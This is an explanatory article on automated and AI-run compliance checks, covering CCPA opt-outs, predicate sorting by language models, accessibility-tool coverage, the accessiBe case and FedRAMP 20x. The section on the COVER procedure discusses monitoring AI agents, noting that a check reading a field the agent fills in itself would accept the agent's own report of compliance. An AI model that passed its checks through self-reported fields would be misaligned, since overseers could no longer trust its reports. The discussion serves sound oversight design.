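# Compliance checks and tests of deployed systems run by AI, and when to trust them

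## What an automated compliance check does and what it would replace

A compliance check tests whether a product, service or organisation meets a written requirement. Health inspectors run such checks on restaurant kitchens, accountants on company ledgers, and security testers on computer networks. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the international guide to compliance decisions from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), divides a check into three steps: measure a property, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do.

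Until recently, people did much of the measuring in compliance checks and made nearly all of the decisions. AI models can now read a company's policies and configurations, work through its website as a customer would, attack its software and judge whether a repair has held. These checks assess a deployed system, meaning a product, service or installation in actual use rather than a copy or description of it. Whether a regulator, buyer or engineer can rely on a "pass" depends on which part of the work the AI did and how it tends to go wrong.

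### One requirement in five steps

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets consumers direct a business at any time not to sell their personal information to third parties or share it with them, according to the text reproduced in Justia's *Consumers’ Right to Opt Out of Sale or Sharing of Personal Information* (2022). "Sharing" here means passing data on for advertising that follows people from site to site. After receiving that direction, the business may not sell or share the data unless the consumer later consents, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A check of this right starts with the written requirement, breaks it into separate conditions, and then moves to evidence, a verdict and a certificate.

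In a manual audit, a lawyer first works out whether a requirement written by legislators or regulators applies to the company. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026), a study of 998 websites, lists the thresholds for the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers a firm doing business in the state if, for example, it has revenue of at least $25 million a year or trades in the data of 100,000 consumers or households. An AI model can easily read the statute, but it cannot find a private company's revenue on its home page. Dawoud and colleagues avoided this problem by reusing an earlier list of sites whose status was known.

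Next comes the splitting of the requirement into predicates, which are single conditions that can each be true or false. CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) do much of this already. (The CPPA is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy.) For a business that collects data online and sells it, the main conditions are these:

- The site accepts an opt-out preference signal, a message that a browser sends automatically on the user's behalf.
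- The site offers at least one other method, such as a form behind a "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" link.
- The business does not require an account, or more information than it needs to act on the request.
- Sale and sharing stop as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days at the latest.
- The business notifies any third party that received the data between the request and the stop, and directs it to comply.
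- The consumer can confirm that the business has processed the request.
- The business waits at least 12 months before asking the consumer to opt back in.

A cookie banner alone does not count as a method, because cookies concern the collection of data and the right concerns its sale.

These conditions take very different amounts of work to check. A visitor to the site can test for the link and the form in a few minutes. The deadline is harder to check because a business that sends out data after an opt-out has not necessarily broken the rule. The regulations describe a business that sells data through instantaneous advertising auctions. It can stop selling a customer's data at once, so it must do so, even though the limit is 15 days. The regulations also describe a marketing company that uploads data to its clients every Friday. It receives an opt-out by post on a Thursday and doesn't finish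 processing it until the following Tuesday, so the customer's data still goes out that Friday. The company stays within the rule as long as it then notifies those clients and directs them to comply.

A lawyer or auditor normally draws up the list of conditions. In Dawoud and colleagues' study, AI models scored the privacy policies, but the researchers tied the scoring rubric to provisions of the act, and a privacy-law expert reviewed it. The list also has to be kept up to date. Pillsbury's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a law firm's blog, reports that the agency's board voted in November 2026 to begin rulemaking on how businesses honour opt-out signals.

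Evidence is the records, measurements or observed behaviour that the verdict will be based on. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous (2020)* shows how people gather it by hand. The researchers searched each home page for an opt-out link. If a site said it sold data but had no link, they checked its privacy policy. When they found an opt-out mechanism, they recorded how the site displayed it and whether the design discouraged people from using it. They also learned to distrust general statements, since many sites denied selling data and then admitted to it in a section written for California. Inside a company, the evidence is more scattered. FTI Consulting's *Operational Evidence is Key*, which covers cybersecurity audits, describes security, IT, human resources, procurement, privacy, legal and compliance teams contributing records. AI can already do much of the collection from outside a company,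 and much of the collection inside it where someone gives it access.

The auditor then reaches a verdict of pass, fail or abstention. It abstains when the evidence does not settle the matter, and the case goes to a person or a further test. *Audits Update* (Ross, 2026), a slide deck by CalPrivacy's chief privacy auditor, ends with a small example, an automatic report on whether people with disabilities can use the document. The document passed 30 of the 32 rules and failed none. The other two, on logical reading order and sufficient colour contrast, were marked "Needs manual check". The summary above these results reads "The checker found no problems in this document", which is literally correct, but a reader who stops there will take the two abstentions for passes.

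A certificate lets others rely on the verdict. California does not require a yearly certificate for opt-outs, but the same regulations require one for cybersecurity audits. The highest-ranking auditor signs a statement that the review was independent and did not rely primarily on management's word. An executive responsible for the audit then attests to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the submission is true. The first certifications are due in April 2028, for businesses with revenue above $100 million. An AI model could fill in the form, but the rules require a named member of the management team to sign it.

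### Why people check so little

Manual checks are usually samples. The American standard, *AS 2315* from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items. It justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time needed to examine everything against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. In one example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects $60,000 for the whole.

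Human audits are also infrequent. The Californian cybersecurity audits will be annual. The law firm Troutman (2026) compares them with a framework, evidently the security standard ISO 27001, that has a certification audit every three years and lighter surveillance audits in between. CalPrivacy set up its audits division only in February 2026. According to Skadden's *CalPrivacy’s New Audits Division Launches Its First Sectoral Audit* (2026), it announced its first industry-wide audit, of gig-economy platforms, on 21 July. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that an AI system is likely to have changed by the time its human assessors finish. The same is largely true of any website whose owner updates it weekly.

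Compliance is also expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 working paper by O'Keefe and Frazier, collects several estimates. California put the initial cost of complying with the CCPA at about $55 billion. Compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States and Canada costs an estimated $61 billion. Another estimate is that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. These figures cover compliance as a whole, which O'Keefe and Frazier define to include re-engineering a product as well as producing the paperwork. None of them isolates the cost of checking, so they don't show how much an automated checker could save.

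O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to lower the cost of complying with any fixed amount of regulation. Much compliance work happens on a computer, they reason, and AI companies are building agents that can do a widening range of computer work. Agents will therefore take over a growing share of compliance tasks, possibly doing them faster, more reliably and more cheaply than professionals do. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they add that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue those firms, so automation might also help the rules achieve their purpose.

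O'Keefe and Frazier note that AI agents cannot do physical work such as guarding a data centre, that some tasks inherently need human input, and that automation cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait. They therefore expect the compliance costs that automation cannot remove to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does, who forecasts costs close to zero. They also advise scepticism towards vendors who say their tools already automate compliance.

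The argument is persuasive about cost, but lowering the cost solves only part of the auditor's problem. The PCAOB standard distinguishes sampling risk, the chance that the items examined are unrepresentative, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong, including a procedure unsuited to its purpose. A checker cheap enough to examine every item every day eliminates sampling risk but does not by itself reduce nonsampling risk. For example, the standard notes that sampling recorded items will never reveal omitted ones. Likewise, an AI model that reads every entry in a company's log of opt-out requests will miss all the requests that a broken form never logged.

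### Script, agent and judge

People use "automated check" for three different jobs.

One method is to run a fixed test script, a program that performs the same steps every time. Dawoud and colleagues wrote a crawler that visited each site's home page under six privacy configurations, one of which sent the opt-out signal, and recorded the cookies the site set. Running the script takes no intelligence once it exists, and any two runs are easy to compare. But a script written around one site's buttons tends to break on the next site, or on the same site after a redesign.

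A check can also use an AI agent to operate the system. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions in software, such as clicking and typing, in pursuit of a goal. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) describes an agent built to navigate the request procedures of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The study covered 456 brokers' websites and concerned a related right, the right to see one's data. The agent looked for the privacy page, found the request form and worked out what the form required, on sites with little in common. It could also get stuck, such as at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or halfway through a form.

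The remaining job is judging evidence. An AI judge is a model asked to decide from the evidence whether a condition is met, and it need not interact with the system. Sun and colleagues keep this step separate by walking through the workflow and recording what happens before classifying the record. If the agent has saved the addresses, the interface text and the path it took, a person can redo the judging without repeating the walk. They can also see whether a bad verdict came from a poor decision or from an agent that never reached the form, which they couldn't tell without the record.

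### Reading about a system and testing it

Checking a document that describes a system is also different from checking the system itself, even when one product does both. Dawoud and colleagues did both for the same websites. Their AI's reading of privacy policies agreed with human labels 97 percent of the time, a good result for a task that used to require a person with some legal training. That figure measures how often the AI understood the policies as a person would, not whether the websites do what the policies promise.

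In the browser measurements, 39 percent of sites subject to the act whose policies claim to honour the opt-out signal showed no reduction in advertising ("targeting") cookies when the browser sent the signal. For third-party cookies, the figure was 47 percent. Dawoud and colleagues rightly do not call these sites violators, since a cookie is a means of collecting data and the sale happens elsewhere, but the results justify a closer look. A checker that read only the policies would have found the promise in every case and had no reason to look further. Dawoud and colleagues also cite a study that completed the whole opt-out process on 330 websites and found that nearly 30 percent of requests failed.

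Regulators also look beyond documents. CalPrivacy employs technologists to find out whether companies' privacy systems "actually work in practice" (CalPrivacy, 2026). California's cybersecurity rules forbid audit findings that rest primarily on management's assertions.

### Two ways to be wrong

A checker gives a false pass when it passes a system that does not comply, or reports a fault as fixed when it is still there. It gives a false fail when it fails a system that does comply, or reports a fault that someone has already fixed. As an invented example, suppose a checker examines 100 websites, 20 of which break the opt-out rule.

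| | Pass | Fail | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly non-compliant | 4 (false passes) | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly compliant | 76 | 2 (false fails) | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 16 | 4 | 100 |

The false-pass rate is the share of truly bad cases that the checker passes, here 4 of 20 websites, or 20 percent. The false-pass share is the share of passes that are wrong, here the same 4 websites out of 80 passes, or 5 percent. A vendor will be tempted to advertise the second figure ("95 percent of our passes are correct"), but a regulator looking for offenders should care more about the first, because one offender in five got through. The false-pass share also depends on how common bad cases are, so a checker with the same 20 percent false-pass rate will have a higher false-pass share in an industry where more websites break the law.

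The false-pass rate and the false-pass share are easy to confuse. Marino and Lane, who design an automated "Inspector" to diagnose violations and a "Mechanic" to repair them, ask for a low rate of false findings of compliance and describe this as high precision. But precision is 100 percent minus the false-pass share, and in the table it is 95 percent even though the false-pass rate is 20 percent. They also call a false pass a "false positive", a term that security engineers commonly use for a false alarm. In the OIML guide, "global consumer's risk" is the closest official term for the false-pass rate, and "specific consumer's risk" for the false-pass share.

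Coverage is the share of a standard's requirements, or of the real faults, that a check can detect at all. Suppose three of the four false passes went to companies that honour the opt-out on their websites but still send customer lists to partners by other routes. No browser test could have caught those three, whereas the fourth was a fault that the test could have detected but missed. Coverage of the real faults is then 17 out of 20, or 85 percent, and a better AI model running the same browser test would not raise it.

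A false pass is usually worse than a false fail because it prompts no further checking. The PCAOB standard notes that after a wrong rejection, further procedures would ordinarily lead the auditor to the correct conclusion, so the audit is less efficient but still effective. In Marino and Lane's design, a finding of compliance ends the loop, so the Mechanic never starts on the repair. A false fail at least puts the case in front of someone who can object, but it can also lead to needless repairs, which may break something that worked, and users will learn to ignore a checker that raises too many false fails.

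When an opt-out fails, there may be nobody else to notice. CalPrivacy points out that most people will never complain to a privacy regulator, because they lack the time or technical knowledge, or cannot see the company's internal systems. A customer who clicked the link and read "Opt-Out Request Honored" has no obvious way to find out that the Friday upload still includes their name.

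## Which requirements a machine can check

A browser test cannot detect customer lists that a company sends out by means other than the browser. More generally, whether a machine can check a requirement depends on what kind of fact would show compliance, and a single rule may require several kinds of fact.

### Four kinds of requirement

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, calls a requirement "decidable" if a procedure with no room for interpretation returns the exact answer from stated facts. Rhodes gives the example of a rule that a firm keep its logs for 24 months. A few lines of code can find the oldest entry, look for gaps and compare the dates, and two runs on the same records will give the same verdict. Counts, lookups and format checks work the same way, as do logical proofs about a configuration, such as a proof that no outside machine can reach a database.

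Other requirements concern what a system does when someone uses it. For example, a person who cannot use a mouse must be able to reach each control on a web page with the keyboard and then leave it. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes a search page with a filter panel. Reading the page's code might establish that the search box has a label and the results have headings, but not whether someone who opens the filter with the keyboard can get back to the results. To find that out, the checker has to open the filter and try to return to the results using the keyboard.

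Some requirements, such as a rule that a disclosure be "adequate", need judgment because whether they are met depends on interpretation and degree. The judgment can be easy, since anyone can see that "conflicts may exist" is a poor disclosure of a particular conflict. Other checks need no judgment but are extremely tedious, such as going through two years of logs by hand. When a requirement does need judgment, a person or an AI judge has to decide, and how accurately an AI judge does so is a separate question.

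Finally, some requirements depend on physical facts that software cannot observe directly. A company might have to keep its server room locked or store its backup tapes in a second building. Software can read the badge reader's log or the tape inventory, but these are only records, and they can be wrong. An AI model could check every line of the inventory and find no errors even if the tapes were not in the second building. A sensor on the server room door would help, as long as someone has confirmed that it is installed on the right door.

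Many rules mix these kinds. Rhodes uses the case of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, and separates the judgment about what is material from the arithmetic on the dates. A working checker would probably need to split the rule further:

| Predicate | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The adviser has a conflict of interest | Facts outside the firm's software, such as shares that the adviser's spouse owns |
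| The conflict is material | Judgment |
| The firm sent the client a disclosure | A fixed procedure, if the mail system keeps reliable records |
| The client can open the disclosure on the firm's website | Observing behaviour: log in as a client and open it |
| The disclosure describes the conflict | Judgment |
| No more than three business days passed | A fixed procedure with two timestamps and a list of public holidays |

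Even the deadline check is only as reliable as the timestamp it counts from. If the adviser mentions the spouse's shares a month late, the code will give the wrong answer even though its arithmetic is correct.

A checker can send a predicate to the wrong method in two ways. Over-claiming, in Rhodes's terms, is using code to settle a matter of judgment. For example, code that searches each disclosure for the word "conflict" will pass every disclosure that contains it, without anyone assessing whether the firm disclosed the conflicts that mattered. Under-claiming is using judgment where code would do, such as paying for an AI judge to compare two dates. Over-claiming is harder to notice because it can produce a false pass that looks like any other pass, while the money wasted by under-claiming appears on a bill.

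These errors also add up. If a checker sorts each predicate correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will sort all six predicates in the table correctly only about 74 percent of the time.

### Whether a model can do the sorting

For a short list of rules, a lawyer can decide once, in advance, which predicates a fixed check can settle. Rhodes considers AI agents that work in finance, healthcare or law under rules their operators did not write. Such an agent may take many actions a day, each subject to many rules, and no reviewer could keep up. The obvious shortcut is to ask a model which predicates a fixed check can settle, and the study tests whether models can tell.

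The test used 832 predicates from six collections. Clear cases came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can verify, and MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions whose answers need a judge. Another 175 predicates came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, and 73 from the rules of a deployed AI agent that handles credit. The remaining 328 were synthetic rules with known answers. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) had to label every predicate as either decidable or a matter of judgment. Repeating this with different instructions and wordings produced about 22,000 labels in total.

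Rhodes measures agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o and Llama each labelled 231 predicates from the EU AI Act and FINRA as either decidable or matters of judgment. GPT-4o labelled 41 as decidable and Llama labelled 145, with 39 on both lists. Both models labelled another 84 as matters of judgment, so they agreed on 123 of the 231, or 53.2 percent. Random labelling in the same proportions would produce agreement 41.8 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

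Agreement between each pair of models, measured by kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text. The four models were not unanimous in labeling 65 percent of the predicates from the EU AI Act and 52 percent of those from FINRA.

Part of the drop comes from how differently the models use the word "decidable". Even if all 41 of GPT-4o's predicates had been on Llama's list, kappa could not have risen above 0.23. GPT-4o and Llama seem to have judged similarly which predicates were more mechanical, but used very different cutoffs for calling them decidable. That similarity is little help to an operator who has to choose one of the cutoffs.

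On regulatory text, the models erred in opposite directions. Llama over-claimed on 37 percent of the true judgment predicates and Sonnet on 22 percent, while GPT-4o under-claimed on 74 percent of the truly decidable ones and Opus on 54 percent. On the credit agent's rules, GPT-4o over-claimed the most, on 71 percent of the judgment predicates, followed by Sonnet on 62 percent, Llama on 46 percent and Opus on 29 percent. An operator who accepted a larger bill to use GPT-4o because it was cautious on regulatory text would not get the same caution on the credit agent's rules.

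Rhodes attributes this shift to the way people write rules for agents. These rules tend to name data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged", so a rule about whether a customer really consented looks like a table lookup. If this explanation is right, the models are most likely to over-claim where software would act on the label without human review.

To test whether the disagreement came from vague instructions, Rhodes tried a much longer version with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of contested predicates fell by 31 percentage points on the EU AI Act and 20 on FINRA, but the new agreement was often wrong. The models became unanimous on 71 regulatory predicates and were right about only 58 percent of them, while calling every predicate decidable would have scored 75 percent. Replacing the eight examples with eight others, equally correct, raised the models' score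 to 76 percent. On the credit agent's rules, the longer instructions did not reduce disagreement.

Rhodes accepts that some of the predicates are ambiguous, which could justify the models' different labels, but points out that models also contradicted themselves. When a fixed template reworded a contested predicate without changing its meaning, Opus changed its label 33 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for clear predicates. For GPT-4o the figures were 44 and 7 percent. Llama showed no such pattern, so these self-contradictions are weaker evidence than the disagreement between models.

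### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

If no single model can do the sorting, an operator could automate only the predicates that all four models call decidable. On regulatory text, all four called 33 predicates decidable and were right on 32, but another 121 decidable predicates went to a judge unnecessarily. On the credit agent's rules, they agreed on 41 and were wrong on seven. Requiring agreement filters out a mistake unless all four models make it.

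Rhodes therefore wanted a second test that did not rely on the labels, and first tried agreement with a reference judge. A model wrote the check that a predicate seemed to imply, and the check and an AI judge separately evaluated the same set of cases. If their verdicts always agreed, the predicate counted as decidable.

This test admitted 43 of 173 predicates from the EU AI Act, and 79 percent of those were actually decidable. However, the judge had given the same verdict in every case for 16 of the 43, so a check that always returned that verdict would match the judge perfectly. Of the other 27, 67 percent were decidable, compared with 62 percent of all predicates with varying verdicts, so for these the test was barely better than picking at random.

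Agreement with a judge measures whether a check can reproduce the judge's verdicts, which is possible even when the verdicts are bad. Suppose a check for an "adequate" disclosure looks for a heading that says "Risks", and the judge also tends to pass any document with that heading. The two will usually agree on documents with that heading, even though neither has assessed whether the disclosure is adequate. If the judge has the same blind spot as the models doing the sorting, it will confirm their mistakes.

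COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify", is the procedure that Rhodes proposes instead. It works as follows:

1. Several models label each predicate. The ones that all of them call decidable go to the front of the queue, and the others follow if the budget allows.
2. A model writes a check. It consists of named facts to read from the record of the agent's action, plus a rule in code that compares, counts or looks up those facts.
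3. COVER rejects the check if the rule just hands back a single fact. A check for "the disclosure is adequate" that reads one fact, "disclosure adequate: yes or no", only moves the judgment to whichever model fills in that fact.
4. The facts must come from fields that the surrounding infrastructure produces and the agent cannot write.
5. Changing one of the facts must change the verdict in at least one case. Otherwise the check may be returning the same answer whatever happens.
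6. Rewording the record with a fixed template must leave the verdict the same.
7. If the check survives all of this, it replaces the AI judge for that predicate. If it fails, crashes or needs a field that the record lacks, the predicate goes to a judge.

The fourth step exposes a problem with the consent rule, under which the credit agent must not set "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a check that read the field would show only that the agent had reported its own compliance.

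COVER made fewer mistakes than unanimity on the credit agent's rules, mostly because it automated less. Of the 73 predicates, 49 were truly decidable. Unanimity admitted 41 predicates, seven of them wrongly, and so found 34 of the decidable ones. COVER admitted 20, three of them wrongly, and found 17. COVER was right about 85 percent of the predicates it admitted, compared with 83 percent for unanimity, but that difference means little with so few predicates. Rhodes had aimed to beat unanimity's accuracy while automating a similar amount, and reports that COVER did not achieve this.

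It also can't determine whether a check covers the whole predicate. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check for it tested only one. Such a check can pass every step and still miss a violation of the other two. To find the gap, someone has to compare the check with the text, which again takes judgment.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. An AI model assigned the "true" labels for the EU AI Act and FINRA predicates. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, kappa between the models was similar, at 0.34 to 0.48, but all the models leaned towards under-claiming rather than erring in opposite directions. The over-claiming rates on agent rules are based on 24 judgment predicates from one company's agent. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were also well behind the leading models by the time the study came out in October 2026. Rhodes later added a model trained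 to reason before answering, which over-claimed on 92 percent of the agent's judgment predicates, but that model was small, so its result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. The problem with AI-assigned labels seems more likely to last, since a stronger labeling model can still make the same mistakes as the models it is checking.

### How much of a real standard a tool covers

Web accessibility offers a broader test, because people have been counting for years how many of its requirements software can check. The standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It consists of numbered "success criteria" at three levels, and laws and policies usually refer to the lower two, A and AA. A website conforms at level AA only if it meets every relevant criterion at both levels.

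A single criterion can include both checks that software can do and checks that it can't. For example, images need a text alternative, or "alt text", which screen readers read aloud to blind users. HTML5 Accessibility's *mind the WCAG automation gap* (2025) explains that software can detect whether this text is present but not whether it conveys the purpose of the image. Its companion article, *a tools errand* (2025), classes only 6 of the 55 WCAG 2.2 criteria at levels A and AA as automated. The other 49 are partly automated, so a tool may find some violations of them but cannot establish that a site complies.

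Vendors often give a much higher number. *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* from Deque, which sells testing tools, found that automated tests detected 57 percent of accessibility issues. The data came from first audits of more than 13,000 pages or page states that Deque's customers had submitted. The automated tests came from axe-core, a popular free checker that applies fixed rules, and people found the remaining issues by hand. Yet axe-core found issues under only 16 of the 50 criteria in the version of WCAG that Deque used.

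Both figures can be right because some faults are far more common than others:

| Success criterion | Issues | Found by axe-core |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between text and background | 88,714 | 83% |
| Name, role and value of controls | 48,287 | 54% |
| Structure and relationships | 36,382 | 45% |
| Parsing (valid page code) | 34,488 | 90% |
| Text alternatives for images and other non-text content | 23,701 | 68% |
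| Order in which the keyboard reaches controls | 9,553 | 0% |
| Use by keyboard alone | 9,412 | 2% |
| Visible marker for the selected control | 7,312 | 0% |
| All 50 criteria | 294,958 | 57% |

Contrast accounts for 30 percent of the issues, and measuring it is mostly arithmetic on two colours. The five most common criteria account for 97 percent of everything axe-core found. One of the five, parsing, is now obsolete, and excluding it lowers the overall figure from 57 to 53 percent.

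Deque argues that the number of issues is the better measure, because a developer usually has to fix missing labels one at a time. That measure is reasonable for planning repairs but a poor guide to what a pass means, since a site fails if it misses even one criterion. If a company fixes everything axe-core reports on a site with the typical mix of faults, the next scan will be clean, but 43 percent of the original issues will remain, including almost all of those that stop people from using a keyboard.

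The 57 percent may also overstate the share of all real faults that axe-core finds, because Deque could count only the issues that either axe-core or its auditors had found. Other tests have produced lower figures. In *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, an archived British government test from 2018, the best tool found 40 percent of the barriers and axe found 29 percent. In *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!*, the accessibility consultant Adrian Roselli describes reviewing a single web page by hand in January 2023. He found almost seven and a half times as many issues as the best tool did, spanning three times as many criteria. One page and one reviewer cannot establish a general rate, but the spread across these tests shows how much a coverage figure depends on which faults the tested pages have.

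Even a perfect WCAG checker would miss some of the problems users have. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites research in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems blind users encountered.

### What AI agents add to the coverage

AI agents can attempt the checks that fixed rules leave out, because they can interpret image descriptions and press keys. Mishra and colleagues gave each criterion its own agent, with written instructions and tools for operating a page, and compared the results with expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms. The agents found 67 of the 78 reported problems, or 86 percent. Axe-core found 36 percent, and a model that saw a screenshot and a description of the page's structure, but could not operate the page, found 67 percent. Observing behaviour should matter most for keyboard problems, and the agents found nine of the ten that both other methods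 had missed.

However, they also reported many more problems, and only 56 percent of these matched one in the expert audits, compared with 90 percent for axe-core. Some of the rest may have been real, because an audit report does not necessarily list every fault on every page, but a person would still have to check each one.

Better evidence and instructions can reduce false alarms. In *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) built an agent for ten criteria that often need manual testing. They started from an existing AI checker, which found 31 percent of the faults in their development cases. More detailed instructions for each criterion raised that to 64 percent, and adding tools that could operate the page and record what happened raised it to 76 percent. The share of reported faults that were false fell from 39 to 31 percent with the instructions, then to 9 percent with the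 tools.

On 197 expert-labelled cases from real web pages, the finished agent found 79 percent of the faults, and 93 percent of its reports were correct. The best earlier AI checker found 44 percent of the faults. But if a case counts as a pass whenever the agent reports no fault, its false-pass rate is still 21 percent, and these results cover only ten of more than fifty criteria.

Results were less encouraging in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent running the model Kimi K2.5 on 662 pages. Half had known violations and half were corrected versions. The agent flagged 94 percent of the pages with violations, but only half of the pages it flagged had any. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was about 0.65, compared with 0.66 for axe-core. A program that flagged every page would have scored 0.67.

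The test itself may be at fault for the agent's poor results. Axe-core's scores imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten of the supposedly clean pages, which is odd for a tool whose makers try hard to avoid false alarms. Some of the corrected pages may still have had faults, as Oyelayo and colleagues acknowledge. The issue axe-core flagged most often in the study also concerned a recommended practice that WCAG does not require. The agent examined long pages in pieces, and a single false alarm in any piece was enough to flag the whole page.

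The agent also tried to repair 308 of the bad pages. It reduced the average number of violations from about 4 to 1.7, but fully fixed only 24 percent of the pages. A single attempt without the agent's retries fully fixed 26 percent, at about two-thirds of the cost. Roughly 30 percent of the repairs changed the page's structure. A page counted as fully fixed if it passed axe-core's checks, which cannot detect most keyboard problems, so even the fixed pages may still have them.

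### The accessiBe case

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against accessiBe for marketing its automated plug-in as a way to make websites fully compliant with WCAG. The plug-in, accessWidget, adjusts a web page while someone is visiting it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe claimed that one line of code would make a website meet 30 percent of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that AI would handle the other 70 percent within 48 hours. The plug-in would then rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. A standard subscription cost $490 a year.

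The 70 percent included keyboard navigation and accurate descriptions of images, which accessiBe said usually involved manual work. People who manually tested websites with the plug-in found problems with both. Pictures of filet mignon and bison had alt text such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A tool that only looks for missing alt text would have passed those pictures. One reservation form did not let keyboard users move to another month, and a screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested manually.

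The harm from such a product goes beyond the subscription fee. In its replies to public comments, the FTC noted that a website owner who relies on an ineffective product, even with good intentions, puts off adopting one that works.

accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, it had to pay $1 million. It also may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant as the content changes, unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The restriction lasts at least 20 years.

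accessiBe can therefore go on selling the plug-in, and could even repeat the claim if it had the evidence. That would be difficult to obtain from automated scans alone. The FTC's complaint cites the W3C, among other experts, for the view that no automated tool can determine by itself whether a website meets accessibility standards, and that people have to test it too.

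## Checking a system from its configuration and logs

A cloud service keeps much of the evidence about its own security in a form that other software can read. A checking program can use the service's application programming interface (API), a channel for requests between programs, to look up which accounts exist, what each one may do, which connections the firewall allows and who logged in yesterday. It can then compare the results with a rule, and repeat the check a few days later with almost no extra work.

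### From query to verdict

Suppose a company's rule is that every administrator uses multi-factor login, meaning that a password alone is not enough and the user also needs something like a security key. The company is invented, but a check of this rule would typically work as follows:

1. The program asks the company's directory for the members of a group called Admins and receives six names.
2. It asks the login system what each of the six needs in order to log in. All six need a password and a security key.
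3. It compares each answer with the rule. A single account that can log in with only a password would fail the whole check.
4. It saves the verdict with the time and the six answers, and a dashboard turns green.
5. Three days later, a scheduler starts the program again.

AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* describes the same arrangement on Amazon's cloud. A timer starts a workflow that collects evidence from the services that record settings and scan for weaknesses. These steps don't need AI. An AI model is more useful beforehand, for writing the queries and working out which settings are relevant to each rule, so its mistakes end up in code that runs unattended.

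Suppose that during an outage a contractor created a seventh administrator account directly on the cloud platform and protected it with only a password. The account has full rights but does not belong to the Admins group, so the program never checks it. The dashboard shows that six of six administrators comply, but only six of seven do. Checking more often won't help, because a program that runs every three days will repeat this false pass about 120 times a year.

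The mistake is easy to make. In the pilot of the US government programme discussed below, each company had to summarise what it would check. A copy of the rule on myctrl.tools gives the example "all employees with privileged access that are members of the Admin group". The contractor is not an employee and the account is not in the group, so a program that followed this description would miss the account for two reasons.

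A better query asks the platform for every account that can perform administrator actions, whatever group it belongs to. The program can also compare that list with the activity log. If an account changed a firewall rule last week but is not on the list, the list is incomplete. This comparison can't find an account that nobody has used yet, so it should supplement the query, not replace it.

The list can also be wrong because the query failed. If the directory returns an empty list, a carelessly written program will pass the company, because "every administrator uses multi-factor login" is logically true when there are no administrators. Many APIs return long lists in pages, and a program that reads only the first page will miss the remaining accounts. In both cases the checker should abstain until someone finds out why the list is short.

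Even with a complete list, a setting shows only what the system is supposed to do. Assessors used to accept a screenshot showing that multi-factor login was switched on. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, an article presented by the technology supplier Carahsoft, government official Ryan Hoesing says he would prefer to know what percentage of each day's logins used it. That percentage is based on logins rather than a list of accounts, so it would include the contractor's account as soon as someone used it. But a percentage can make a serious fault look small. If 9,980 of 10,000 logins used a second factor, the result is 99.8 percent, and all 20 exceptions could be the contractor's.

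### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for US government agencies. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) describes its older process, Rev 5, in which a provider writes a security plan that often runs to 800 or 1,000 pages, an independent assessor audits it, and an agency authorises the service. The assessments are annual, so the plan may describe settings that engineers changed months ago.

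FedRAMP launched a new process, 20x, in March 2025. The law already required a way to automate security assessments, and FedRAMP argued in an April proposal that automatically producing and reviewing the same documents would not meet that requirement. The proposal introduced Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP expected that software could often use technical configurations to determine whether each one was true or false.

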